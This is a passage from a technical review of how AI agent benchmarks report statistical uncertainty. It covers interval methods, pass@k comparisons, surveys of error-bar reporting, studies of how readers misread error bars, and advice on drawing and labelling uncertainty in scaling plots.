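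*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that the trained Qwen3.8-27B "surpasses" GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, by 2.5 and 3.4 points. This is true on the benchmark's own 507 tasks, since rerun noise in these averages is well below a point, but the evidence is weaker for new business tasks. If the models' scores are treated as independent, the leads there are only 0.9 and 1.5 standard errors. Pairing the scores by task could make the leads significant at the 5% level, but Qwen's scores would need a correlation above about 0.8 with Astra's and about 0.4 with Kimi-K3's. The trained model's 9-point lead over its untrained version is four standard errors even without pairing.

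### Choosing the best of several variants

Developers often try several prompts or scaffolds and report the best score. Even if the variants are equally good, that score is too high because it comes from the luckiest run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five single runs exceeds the true score by 1.7 points on average, the best of ten by 2.3 and the best of twenty by 2.8. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, ten runs of the same agent, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, averaged 22.3%, and the best scored 25.2%. If the runs had used ten different prompts, developers might have reported the best as a 3-point improvement.

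Rerunning the winner and using only the new runs removes this kind of luck and takes little extra compute. It doesn't help if the developer has tuned the agent to the benchmark's particular tasks, because the advantage will reappear on every rerun. Holding back some tasks until the final comparison deals with both problems. If neither is possible, the evaluator can divide the 5% significance level by the number of variants, so the best of ten would need a p-value below 0.005. This works only if the paper's count includes every variant the developers tried.

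### Curves at unequal budgets

Two agents compared at the same k may use very different numbers of tokens. Judging by the average tokens per step and steps per attempt in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 processed roughly 390,000 tokens per attempt and GPT-5.4 about 150,000. Two attempts by GPT-5.4 therefore used fewer tokens than one by Opus 5.

The published figures are enough to estimate GPT-5.4's pass@2, the share of tasks it would solve in at least one of two attempts. For a task with pass rate p, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p), so the benchmark's pass@2 equals pass@1 plus the average within-task variance. For GPT-5.4 that variance is about 0.10, which gives a pass@2 of about 75%, compared with 66.5% for a single attempt by Opus 5. The two models are tied with one attempt each, but GPT-5.4 is well ahead with two attempts, which use about as many tokens as one attempt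 by Opus 5.

Whether that matters depends on how the agent is used. A second attempt helps only if someone can tell that the first one failed and can undo its effects, and a refund to the wrong customer may be impossible to undo. Token prices also differ between models, so cost is a more useful horizontal axis for a buyer.

For curves of success against tokens, the paired method works at any budget chosen in advance. For each task, the evaluator calculates the share of each agent's attempts that had succeeded within that budget and uses the difference between the two shares as the dᵢ above. A bootstrap over tasks can produce a band for the difference across the whole range of budgets, provided that both agents' attempts at each task are kept together. The comparison should end where the shorter curve ends, because extending it would require extrapolation for one of the agents.

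### Which rankings are stable?

*Don't Pass@k* argues that evaluators should rank models by a Bayesian estimate instead of pass@k because the ranking settles after fewer attempts. It tested 11 language models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per question, and measured how many attempts each ranking needed to match the final one and stay there. On HMMT 2025, the Bayesian ranking needed 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On AIME 2025, the Bayesian ranking had not settled after 80 attempts.

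This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian estimate than it appears. The paper proves that, with its default prior, the estimate always produces the same order as the plain average score. The final ranking used as the reference was also ordered by average score. Pass@8 measures something different, so it may disagree with that order no matter how precisely one measures it. The results show that rankings by average score quickly reach their own final order, but not that rankings by pass@k or pass^k would be slow to reach theirs.

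A ranking's stability also depends on how far apart the agents are on the measure used. In the Thinkingbox results, pass@1 clearly separates Claude Opus 5 from GPT-6 Astra but not Astra from Kimi-K3. Pass^20 is noisier for each agent and does not clearly separate Opus 5 from Astra, but it puts Astra and Kimi-K3 32 points apart, about twelve times the gap's standard error. The most stable measure therefore depends on which agents are being compared.

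Reliably ranking two models with similar scores takes a lot of data on any measure. In a simulation with 30 questions, *Don't Pass@k* compared two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts per question, the better model ranked first 84% of the time. Raising this to 95% took 199 attempts per question, or almost 6,000 per model, and the resulting order applies only to those 30 questions.

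The paper sensibly allows ties, but its method can hide real differences. It gives neighboring models the same rank if the test finds no significant difference between them, so models that are far apart can share a rank if the gaps between neighbors are small. Under that rule, the Terminal-Bench re-analysis would assign only two ranks to 26 agents, even though it found significant differences in 77% of the pairs. Reporting a range of ranks for each agent avoids this. If three agents are significantly better than a given agent and ten are significantly worse, its rank among the 26 is somewhere from 4th to 16th.

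## Surveys of what published evaluations report, and why uncertainty is left out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. The papers were drawn from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189 articles, a language model narrowed these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445. A team of 29 experts then coded each paper against a fixed list of questions. The 16.0% includes papers that used an unsuitable method, so the share with sound intervals is probably lower.

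The review's coding contains some error. Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 papers coded twice, and agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across all the questions. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two codings matched on 76% of papers. The review doesn't give a separate figure for agent benchmarks, and it leaves out evaluations that companies publish outside conferences.

There is less evidence about agents specifically. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark of agents that extract facts about fruit-fly genes from the literature, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential agent benchmarks whose papers give scores without confidence intervals or significance tests. These five are prominent examples, not a random sample. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored eight agent papers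 and four older benchmark papers on how fully they described their evaluations. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the older ones 0.66. A single auditor scored the papers on five items, which did not include error bars.

Two larger audits suggest that much of the information needed to calculate an interval is also missing. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results from 30 organizations. Every agent result lacked a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. None of the audit's three main findings covers how often results include error bars. Its test for conflicting scores ignores sampling variation and flagged 94 of 181 groups of results from several organizations because the scores differed by more than 5%. Chance could explain some of these conflicts. On a benchmark of 30 tasks with pass rates spread evenly from 0 to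 100%, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 5 points about 64% of the time.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the headline score, and most dropped such runs without any visible count. If the agent would have failed most of the dropped runs, the pass rate is too high, and an interval calculated from the remaining runs is centered too high.

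There is no comparable count for 2026. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* says statistical methods have been adopted unevenly. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo reports seeing more error bars on developers' charts, usually showing one standard error, but this is an informal impression. No one knows how often the published intervals are wrong, either. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) examines one mistake, treating every pairwise comparison between agents as independent evidence, and says that measuring how common it is would take a systematic review.

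### What "95%" and "±" mean in recent agent papers

Four papers from 2026 show how differently authors measure uncertainty when they do report it.

*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in epigenomics, the study of how cells regulate their genes, with three attempts per task. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with a scaffold called Pi, passed 45.0% of its attempts. The 95% confidence interval, 36.3% to 53.7%, is a t interval over the 106 task averages, so it estimates performance on new tasks of the same kind. It assumes the tasks are independent, which is doubtful because they come from a handful of datasets. The paper also reports that some mistakes recur across related tasks.

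*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) ran agents five times on 101 programming tasks for Microsoft's business software and bootstrapped the five pass rates to get an interval. Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code scaffold scored 68.5%, with an interval of 65.7% to 71.3%. The paper states that this interval covers only reruns on the same tasks. It is probably too narrow even for that, because five values are too few for a bootstrap. If run scores are normally distributed, such an interval contains the true value roughly 85% of the time, and a t interval would be about 1.6 times as wide. The published figures imply a margin of 6 to 8 points for new tasks, instead of 2.8. Sun and Hansen also repeat any run that ends without a submission, even if the agent never finished. This could raise the scores, and the interval would not reflect it.

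Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, tested 14 agents on 107 planning and scheduling problems. They ran 13 of the agents only once. The top agent scored 35.5% and the runner-up 34.6%, a difference of one problem. For the remaining agent, the appendix gives the standard deviation over three runs, which Li and colleagues note describes the spread of single runs and is not a confidence interval. This standard deviation may also be too small, because they chose one of the three runs for its similarity to the results in their main table.

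Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, studied 50 customer-service tasks for an airline and argued that the rules for seven of them are ambiguous, so an agent could fail despite making a defensible choice. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its attempts at those seven tasks and 64.5% at the other 43. Cao resampled single attempts as if they were independent, although each task was attempted four times. For GPT-5's gap of 32 points, that method gives an interval of roughly 14 to 51 points. This is too narrow if the claim is about ambiguous tasks in general, because the sample has only seven of them and a t interval runs from about −2 to 67. If the claim is only about these 50 tasks, Cao's interval is too wide, and the appropriate one is about 18 to 46.

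Applying all four methods to the same result shows how much these choices matter. In EpiBench, GPT-5.5 with Pi passed 36 tasks three times, 13 twice, nine once and 48 never.

| Method | Paper | Number after "45.0% ±" |
|---|---|---|
| t interval over task averages | Muralidharan and colleagues | 8.7 |
| Bootstrap of single attempts | Cao | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation across runs | Li and colleagues | about 2.6 |
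| Bootstrap of run scores | Sun and Hansen | about 2 |

The last two numbers are estimates, because the paper doesn't give a score for each run. A reader comparing the ± values in two papers could easily conclude that one experiment was four times as precise as the other, even if the data were identical.

The meaning of error bars sometimes changes within a paper. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), the 95% intervals reflect variation from rerunning a fixed benchmark, while the ± values are standard errors clustered by task, and the paper explains both. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate their main intervals over tasks, as EpiBench later did. But when they break down pass rates by the number of steps the agent took, their standard errors match a formula that treats every run as independent.

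### Reasons for leaving uncertainty out

Cost is the best-documented reason for leaving out uncertainty. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper about making agent benchmarks harder and broader, reports no error bars and says the cost of model access ruled out additional runs. *FlyAOC* attributes the missing intervals in the five benchmarks it lists to expense. Sun and Hansen say cost was one consideration in choosing five runs.

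Repeated attempts can be expensive. Claude Opus 5 used roughly 390,000 tokens per attempt on Thinkingbox, so one attempt at each of the 507 tasks takes about 200 million tokens, and 20 attempts at each take about 4 billion. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi put a full run of SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld at thousands of dollars per model. Other benchmarks are cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 14 cents per attempt on SpatialBench, so three attempts at all 146 tasks cost about $63.

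Cost can explain why authors don't repeat runs, but not why they leave out error bars, because one attempt per task is enough to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. For the top scorer on ORAgentBench, which passed 38 of 107 tasks in its only run, that interval is 26.5% to 45.3%. *A Matter of TASTE* reports pass^3 for one set of tasks, which requires at least three attempts at each task, so it could have included an interval over those tasks without any more runs.

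Leaderboards that show a single number per agent may also help explain why uncertainty is left out. Reuel and colleagues found that every record in their collection included a score, while most other fields were usually empty. Readers are unlikely to see an interval if the database has no field for one, but evaluators might not have calculated one even if the leaderboard had included that field.

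Repeated runs since the original SWE-bench paper have shown that a model at temperature 0 can give different answers to the same prompt, but some evaluators may believe that it always gives the same one. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that evaluation software often treats models as deterministic. In the SWE-bench paper, according to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, models always chose the most probable next token and generated one solution per task. A belief that the answers never vary could explain this design, but so could a wish to save money.

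Some researchers may also leave out uncertainty out of habit, having learned to compare models on older, larger question-and-answer benchmarks, though this is conjecture. With 9,622 independent questions, the standard error is at most about half a percentage point, so omitting it does little harm. With 100 agent tasks, it can be 5 points.

Some authors may also omit intervals because they are unsure which formula to use, though this explanation, while plausible, is also untested. The four papers above use four different methods, and even specialists disagree about when the normal approximation is good enough. An author might reasonably worry that a reviewer will object to whichever interval the paper uses. None of the papers discussed here gives this as a reason for omitting one.

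Developers may leave out error bars because they make it harder to announce a lead. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the technical reports of 117 models and blamed selective reporting and marketing for distorting benchmark use. Their analysis measures how well benchmarks separate models, so it doesn't test why companies leave results out. Reuel and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside group had reported. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside groups supplied 16.6% of them on average. This difference could reflect carelessness or secrecy about methods as much as a wish to hide a narrow lead.

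### When a bare score is enough

The best argument for omitting an interval is that many benchmarks are not samples from a larger population. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks, and 7.0% used it exclusively. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* takes the strict position that, without a defined population to sample from or a good reason to treat leaderboard entries as interchangeable, comparisons among them describe those entries exactly but cannot be generalized to future ones. By the same logic, "the agent passed 38 of these 107 tasks on this run" needs no error bar.

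That statement is correct, but most readers want to know how the agent will do on other tasks. An interval that treats the tasks as a random sample usually understates the uncertainty about this, but it is closer to the truth than an interval of zero width. If two agents are indistinguishable even with this optimistic interval, the benchmark gives no good reason to prefer one of them. Even on the same tasks, an agent's score will vary from run to run.

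Another argument for leaving out uncertainty is that some differences are too large to doubt. In BC-Bench, GPT-4.1 fixed 16.6% of the bugs and the best agent fixed 68.5%, and no reasonable calculation would reverse that order. But headlines are usually about the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps are small. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analysed 14 public benchmarks and, on 12 of them, could not separate the leading model from at least one rival. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of 173 entries shared the top tier, and two entries tied at positions 9 and 10 could each have ranked anywhere from 5th to 21st.

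Luck also tends to inflate the top score, as it does when developers report the best of several variants. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this inflation at 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.1 points on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The estimate exceeded 1 point on half of the benchmarks.

Finally, evaluators may prefer to spend their money on more tasks instead of more runs, which is the right choice for claims about new tasks. The EpiBench counts imply that a single run of the 106 tasks would have given a margin of about ±9.6 points. Running each task three times reduced it only to ±8.7, whereas spreading the same 318 attempts over 318 independent tasks would have reduced it to about ±5.5. New tasks take a lot of work to write, though, and Sun and Hansen curated all of theirs by hand. The smaller margin is a good reason to run each task only once, but evaluators can still calculate an interval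 from those single attempts at no extra cost.

### Rules that ask for error bars

The best-known rule comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the conference first proposed a reproducibility checklist in late 2018 and made it compulsory for submissions in 2019. The checklist included an item on clearly defined error bars. 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission. For many items, papers that answered "yes" tended to have higher acceptance rates, so authors seem to have little to lose by reporting more, though stronger papers may have been more thorough to begin with.

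The current version asks whether a paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other information about statistical significance. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), an experiment in which a language model checked authors' answers, reproduces this question. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes the full guidelines. Authors should answer "yes" if at least the main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or tests. They should also state:

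- which sources of variation the error bars capture
- how they calculated the error bars, and under what assumptions
- whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

Bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper labels them. The guidelines also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

Following these requirements would clear up most of the confusion between the four papers above. But the checklist's examples of variation, such as the choice of training data and the random starting values, come mostly from training models. An author could follow every instruction and still treat repeated attempts at one task as independent.

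A paper can also meet the checklist's requirement without reporting error bars, as long as it answers the question about them. *A Matter of TASTE* answers "no" and explains why. *SHARP* (2025), a paper on generating training problems for reasoning models, acknowledges in its checklist that its main results have no error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. Such answers are at least honest, and they give readers information that is missing from the results tables.

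It is unclear how many authors comply. The 16% that Bean and colleagues found suggests that most don't, since many of those papers appeared after the checklist became compulsory at NeurIPS. But their sample combines six conferences with different rules, and they don't report a separate figure for NeurIPS. The checklist doesn't apply to company announcements or most leaderboards, because these never go through conference review.

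Masters and colleagues propose instead that evaluators publish a record of every attempt, including failed and excluded ones, along with the procedure that turned those records into a score. Readers could then calculate the interval that suits their own question, even if the authors chose a different one or none. For pass/fail results, much less data can be enough. The EpiBench recalculations above needed only the number of tasks that the agent passed zero, one, two and three times.

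## Experiments on how readers interpret error bars, and how to draw them

Readers often judge whether one agent beats another by whether the agents' error bars touch. The meaning of touching bars depends on what the bars represent and whether the agents attempted the same tasks.

### Bars that just touch

In the earlier example of two independent scores, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, a gap of 8.3 points was enough for significance at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlapped until the gap reached 11.8 points, where the p-value is 0.006. Bars of one standard error touch at a gap of 6 points, which is 1.41 standard errors of the difference and gives a p-value of 0.16.

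If the agents attempt the same tasks, the p-values also depend on the correlation between their pass rates across tasks:

| Correlation | Bars of one standard error touch | 95% intervals touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | p = 0.16 | p = 0.006 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.046 | p = 0.00009 |
| 0.8 | p = 0.002 | p < 0.000001 |

*Independent t-tests and the 83% confidence interval* (2014) proposes drawing 83% intervals as a shortcut, because the intervals of two independent averages just touch when the difference between the averages has a p-value of about 0.05. If the averages had a correlation of 0.5, the right level would be 67%. The correlation varies between pairs of agents on a plot, so no single level works for all pairs.

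Researchers are not good at this judgement even in the independent case. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a figure on a website until the difference between two averages looked just significant at the 5% level. They received 473 usable responses. According to R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), the average placement corresponded to a p-value of 0.009 for 95% intervals and 0.109 for standard error bars.

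In the example above, those placements correspond to gaps of about 11.1 and 6.8 points, but the correct gap is 8.3 for both. Each is close to the gap at which bars of that kind just touch. So many respondents probably used the same touching rule for both kinds of bar, although we can't tell from an average how many did.

*Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) adds that a large majority of the researchers in that study overlooked statements that both averages came from the same people, and read the bars as if the groups were independent. Two agents' scores on one benchmark are also paired, because both agents attempt the same tasks. Cumming and Finch call the separate bars "irrelevant" for such comparisons and recommend plotting the average difference, with its own interval, on its own axis.

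### Solid bars and soft edges

In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) recruited 240 members of the public through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and showed each of them 36 charts. Some saw bar charts with error bars, while others saw box plots, violin plots (whose width shows how plausible each value is) or gradient plots, which are solid within the 95% interval and fade out beyond it.

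In one experiment, 96 people saw an average with its margin of error and judged how likely a possible outcome was. With bar charts, they judged outcomes inside the bar to be more likely than outcomes equally far from the average but above the bar. Three other chart designs didn't produce this bias. In another experiment, 96 people predicted which of two candidates would win an election, or answered similar questions about snowfall and investments. When the difference was not statistically significant, their average confidence was 4.42 out of 7 with bar charts and 4.15 with the other designs.

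That effect is small, and Correll and Gleicher say its practical importance is hard to determine. The box plots also had hard edges but did about as well as the gradients in both respects. The results are therefore stronger evidence against solid bars than against hard-edged intervals, and a scaling plot made of lines and points has no solid bars.

An experiment on researchers provides better evidence for soft edges. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 113 people who use statistics in their work. Each saw results of an invented drug trial as text with a p-value, as a classic 95% interval, as a gradient plot and as a violin plot. They used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate their confidence that the drug had an effect.

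The evidence hardly changes between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, but the typical respondent's confidence fell by 0.29 with the classic interval and by 0.15 with gradient and violin plots, which have soft edges. The drop was largest among respondents from statistics and machine learning. Every respondent saw one average at a time, with an explanation of the chart beside it, so the benefit of soft edges may be smaller on a plot with six overlapping curves.

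### Precise averages and unpredictable outcomes

Even a correctly read confidence interval can make an improvement look more dependable than it is. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), participants imagined a contest in which they could rent a special boulder that usually slides farther. Some saw 95% confidence intervals for the average distances, while others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show how much individual slides vary. Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those whose chart and caption showed only confidence intervals put their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw only prediction intervals. The true chance was 57%. Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three further experiments in *An illusion of predictability in scientific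 results* and concluded that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

Prediction intervals are of little use for pass/fail results, because a single attempt can only score 0 or 1. An evaluator can instead report how many tasks had different results. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, where agent A scored 60% and agent B scored 70%, their results differed on 16 of the 100 tasks, so someone who switched from A to B would notice no difference on most tasks.

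### How laboratories and evaluators draw uncertainty now

Arawjo describes several current charts in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Google DeepMind reports the accuracy of a multi-agent mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. Scale AI prints a number after "±" without defining it, and its full leaderboard calls it only a "range". Epoch AI labels the bars in its interactive chart as standard errors in only two of the views. METR's time-horizon chart was the only one Arawjo found with 95% intervals, but they are so faint that readers could miss them.

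A note on some recent Anthropic results reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which suggests that the bars cover only the variation from rerunning the same tasks. The note doesn't specify whether the bars show a standard error or an interval, so a reader could misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of two.

Unlabelled error bars also appear outside AI. Among papers from a visualization conference, Correll and Gleicher looked at 46 that plotted averages. Of these, 36 had error bars, and 22 of the 36 didn't label them.

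Some charts have more basic faults. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) discusses a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in which GPT-5's bar, at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, was taller than the older o3's, at 69.1%. It also lists truncated axes as a common mistake because they make small gains look like breakthroughs.

### Drawing choices with experimental support

Evaluators should draw the uncertainty instead of only stating it in the text. In a third experiment by Correll and Gleicher, 48 people read a possible outcome and a margin of error below a bar chart. When the chart also had error bars, people's predictions followed the plotted average 91.6% of the time. Without error bars, their predictions followed it only 62.2% of the time, yet people were more confident.

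The vertical axis should normally run from 0 to 100%. In a second experiment by Hofman and colleagues, participants who saw confidence intervals offered an average of 88 "Ice Dollars" for a boulder with a small advantage. The average was 70 when the axis covered the range of single slides, which is closer to the 52 offered by participants who saw prediction intervals. Applying this result to pass rates is an extrapolation, but single attempts do range from 0 to 100%.

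95% intervals are a better default than standard errors. Respondents in the 2005 study demanded too much evidence of a difference when the bars showed 95% intervals and too little when they showed standard errors, and missing a real difference usually does less harm than reporting a false one. Labeling the bars helps but may not be enough, because those respondents apparently treated the two kinds much alike.

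For a plot with one or two agents, error bars with soft edges are worth trying. Arawjo proposes a solid 95% interval that fades to 20% opacity at the 99% limits and 2% at the 99.9% limits. If the intervals come from a bootstrap, the 99.9% limits need care because only five of 10,000 resamples fall beyond each one.

### Drawing choices based on calculation or judgement

The remaining advice follows from the mathematics of the intervals or from judgement about what readers will find clear.

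Each error bar should have separately calculated upper and lower limits. For nine passes in ten attempts, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 55.5% to 99.7%, so the bar extends 34.5 points below the observed 90% and 9.7 points above it. Cutting off the Wald interval at 100% would hide the impossible values but leave the lower limit at 71%, which is much too high.

Using a logarithmic effort axis doesn't change the limits of a vertical interval. A horizontal interval, however, needs two calculated endpoints. For example, drawing METR's lopsided interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as symmetric around the estimate would extend it to negative times, which a logarithmic axis can't show.

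A curve of success against tokens stays level between successes, so its band should move in steps too. In the Python library Matplotlib, with the limits already calculated at each budget, the code is:

```
ax.set_xscale("log")
ax.set_ylim(0, 1)
ax.step(budget, rate, where="post")
ax.fill_between(budget, lower, upper, step="post", alpha=0.2)
```

The caption should state whether the intervals are pointwise or simultaneous. A sensible convention is to draw pointwise intervals as separate bars at a few budgets chosen in advance and keep continuous shading for simultaneous bands, because readers of a shaded plot are likely to pick any budget they like. If some attempts stopped early, a row of numbers under the axis can show how many were still running at each budget.

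Comparisons belong in a second panel below the main one, with the same effort axis and a line at zero. For the agents that scored 70% and 60%, the separate Clopper-Pearson intervals overlap, at 60% to 79% and 50% to 70%, but the paired t interval for the difference is 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero. The second panel can also show a small gap at a larger scale without shortening the main panel's score axis.

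Solid lines should end where the measurements end. A dashed line can continue the curve, but a narrow band around it would suggest precision that the data don't provide. Instead, a bracket next to the dashed line can show the guaranteed range, which ran from about 50% to almost 100% for pass@100 in the earlier example. If no such range is available, the evaluator can draw the predictions of two or three formulas that fit the measurements equally well.

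More than about three overlapping bands are hard to tell apart. With more agents, a grid of small panels works better, where each panel shows one agent in color and the others as thin grey lines. All panels need the same axes. If the plot uses error bars instead of bands, bars at the same budget can be shifted slightly sideways so they don't overlap. On a logarithmic axis, this means multiplying each agent's horizontal position by a slightly different factor.

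### A model caption

The following caption describes an invented experiment:

> The upper panel shows success rate against token budget for agents A and B on 120 tasks. Each agent made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 10 million tokens. Lines show the share of attempts that had succeeded within each budget, averaged over tasks. Bars show pointwise 95% Gaffke intervals over the 120 task averages, at three budgets we chose before the experiment. The lower panel shows A minus B with an approximate simultaneous 95% band from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of tasks, which keep all ten attempts at each task together. Both kinds of interval concern performance on new tasks of the same kind and assume that tasks are independent. Dashed lines beyond 10 million tokens are predictions from a fitted logistic curve, and the intervals do not apply to them.

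If the claim were only about these 120 tasks, the evaluator would resample each agent's attempts within each task and replace "new tasks of the same kind" with "reruns of these 120 tasks". The bars would also need a fixed-benchmark method, such as a standard error computed from each task's pass rate.

### Data to release with the plot

AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, asks for enough information that others can understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For a scaling plot, a file with one row per attempt is enough to recompute almost everything:

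| Recorded for each attempt | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Task identifier and source, such as the repository | Resampling tasks or sources, and pairing agents by task |
| Versions and settings of the model and scaffold | Checking that all attempts come from the same agent |
| Start time, machine and run number | Looking for disturbances that affected many attempts at once |
| Result or score, and version of the grader | Calculating pass@k, pass^k and other intervals |
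| Tokens, time and cost, at first success and at the end | Redrawing the curve against another measure of effort |
| Token and time limits, and why the attempt ended | Handling interrupted attempts with the Kaplan-Meier method |
| Whether the evaluator excluded the attempt, and why | Restoring excluded attempts |

The hypothetical experiment would need only 1,200 rows. An evaluator who wants to keep the tasks from leaking into training data can replace their names with code numbers. Each task must have the same code for both agents so that other people can calculate the paired difference.
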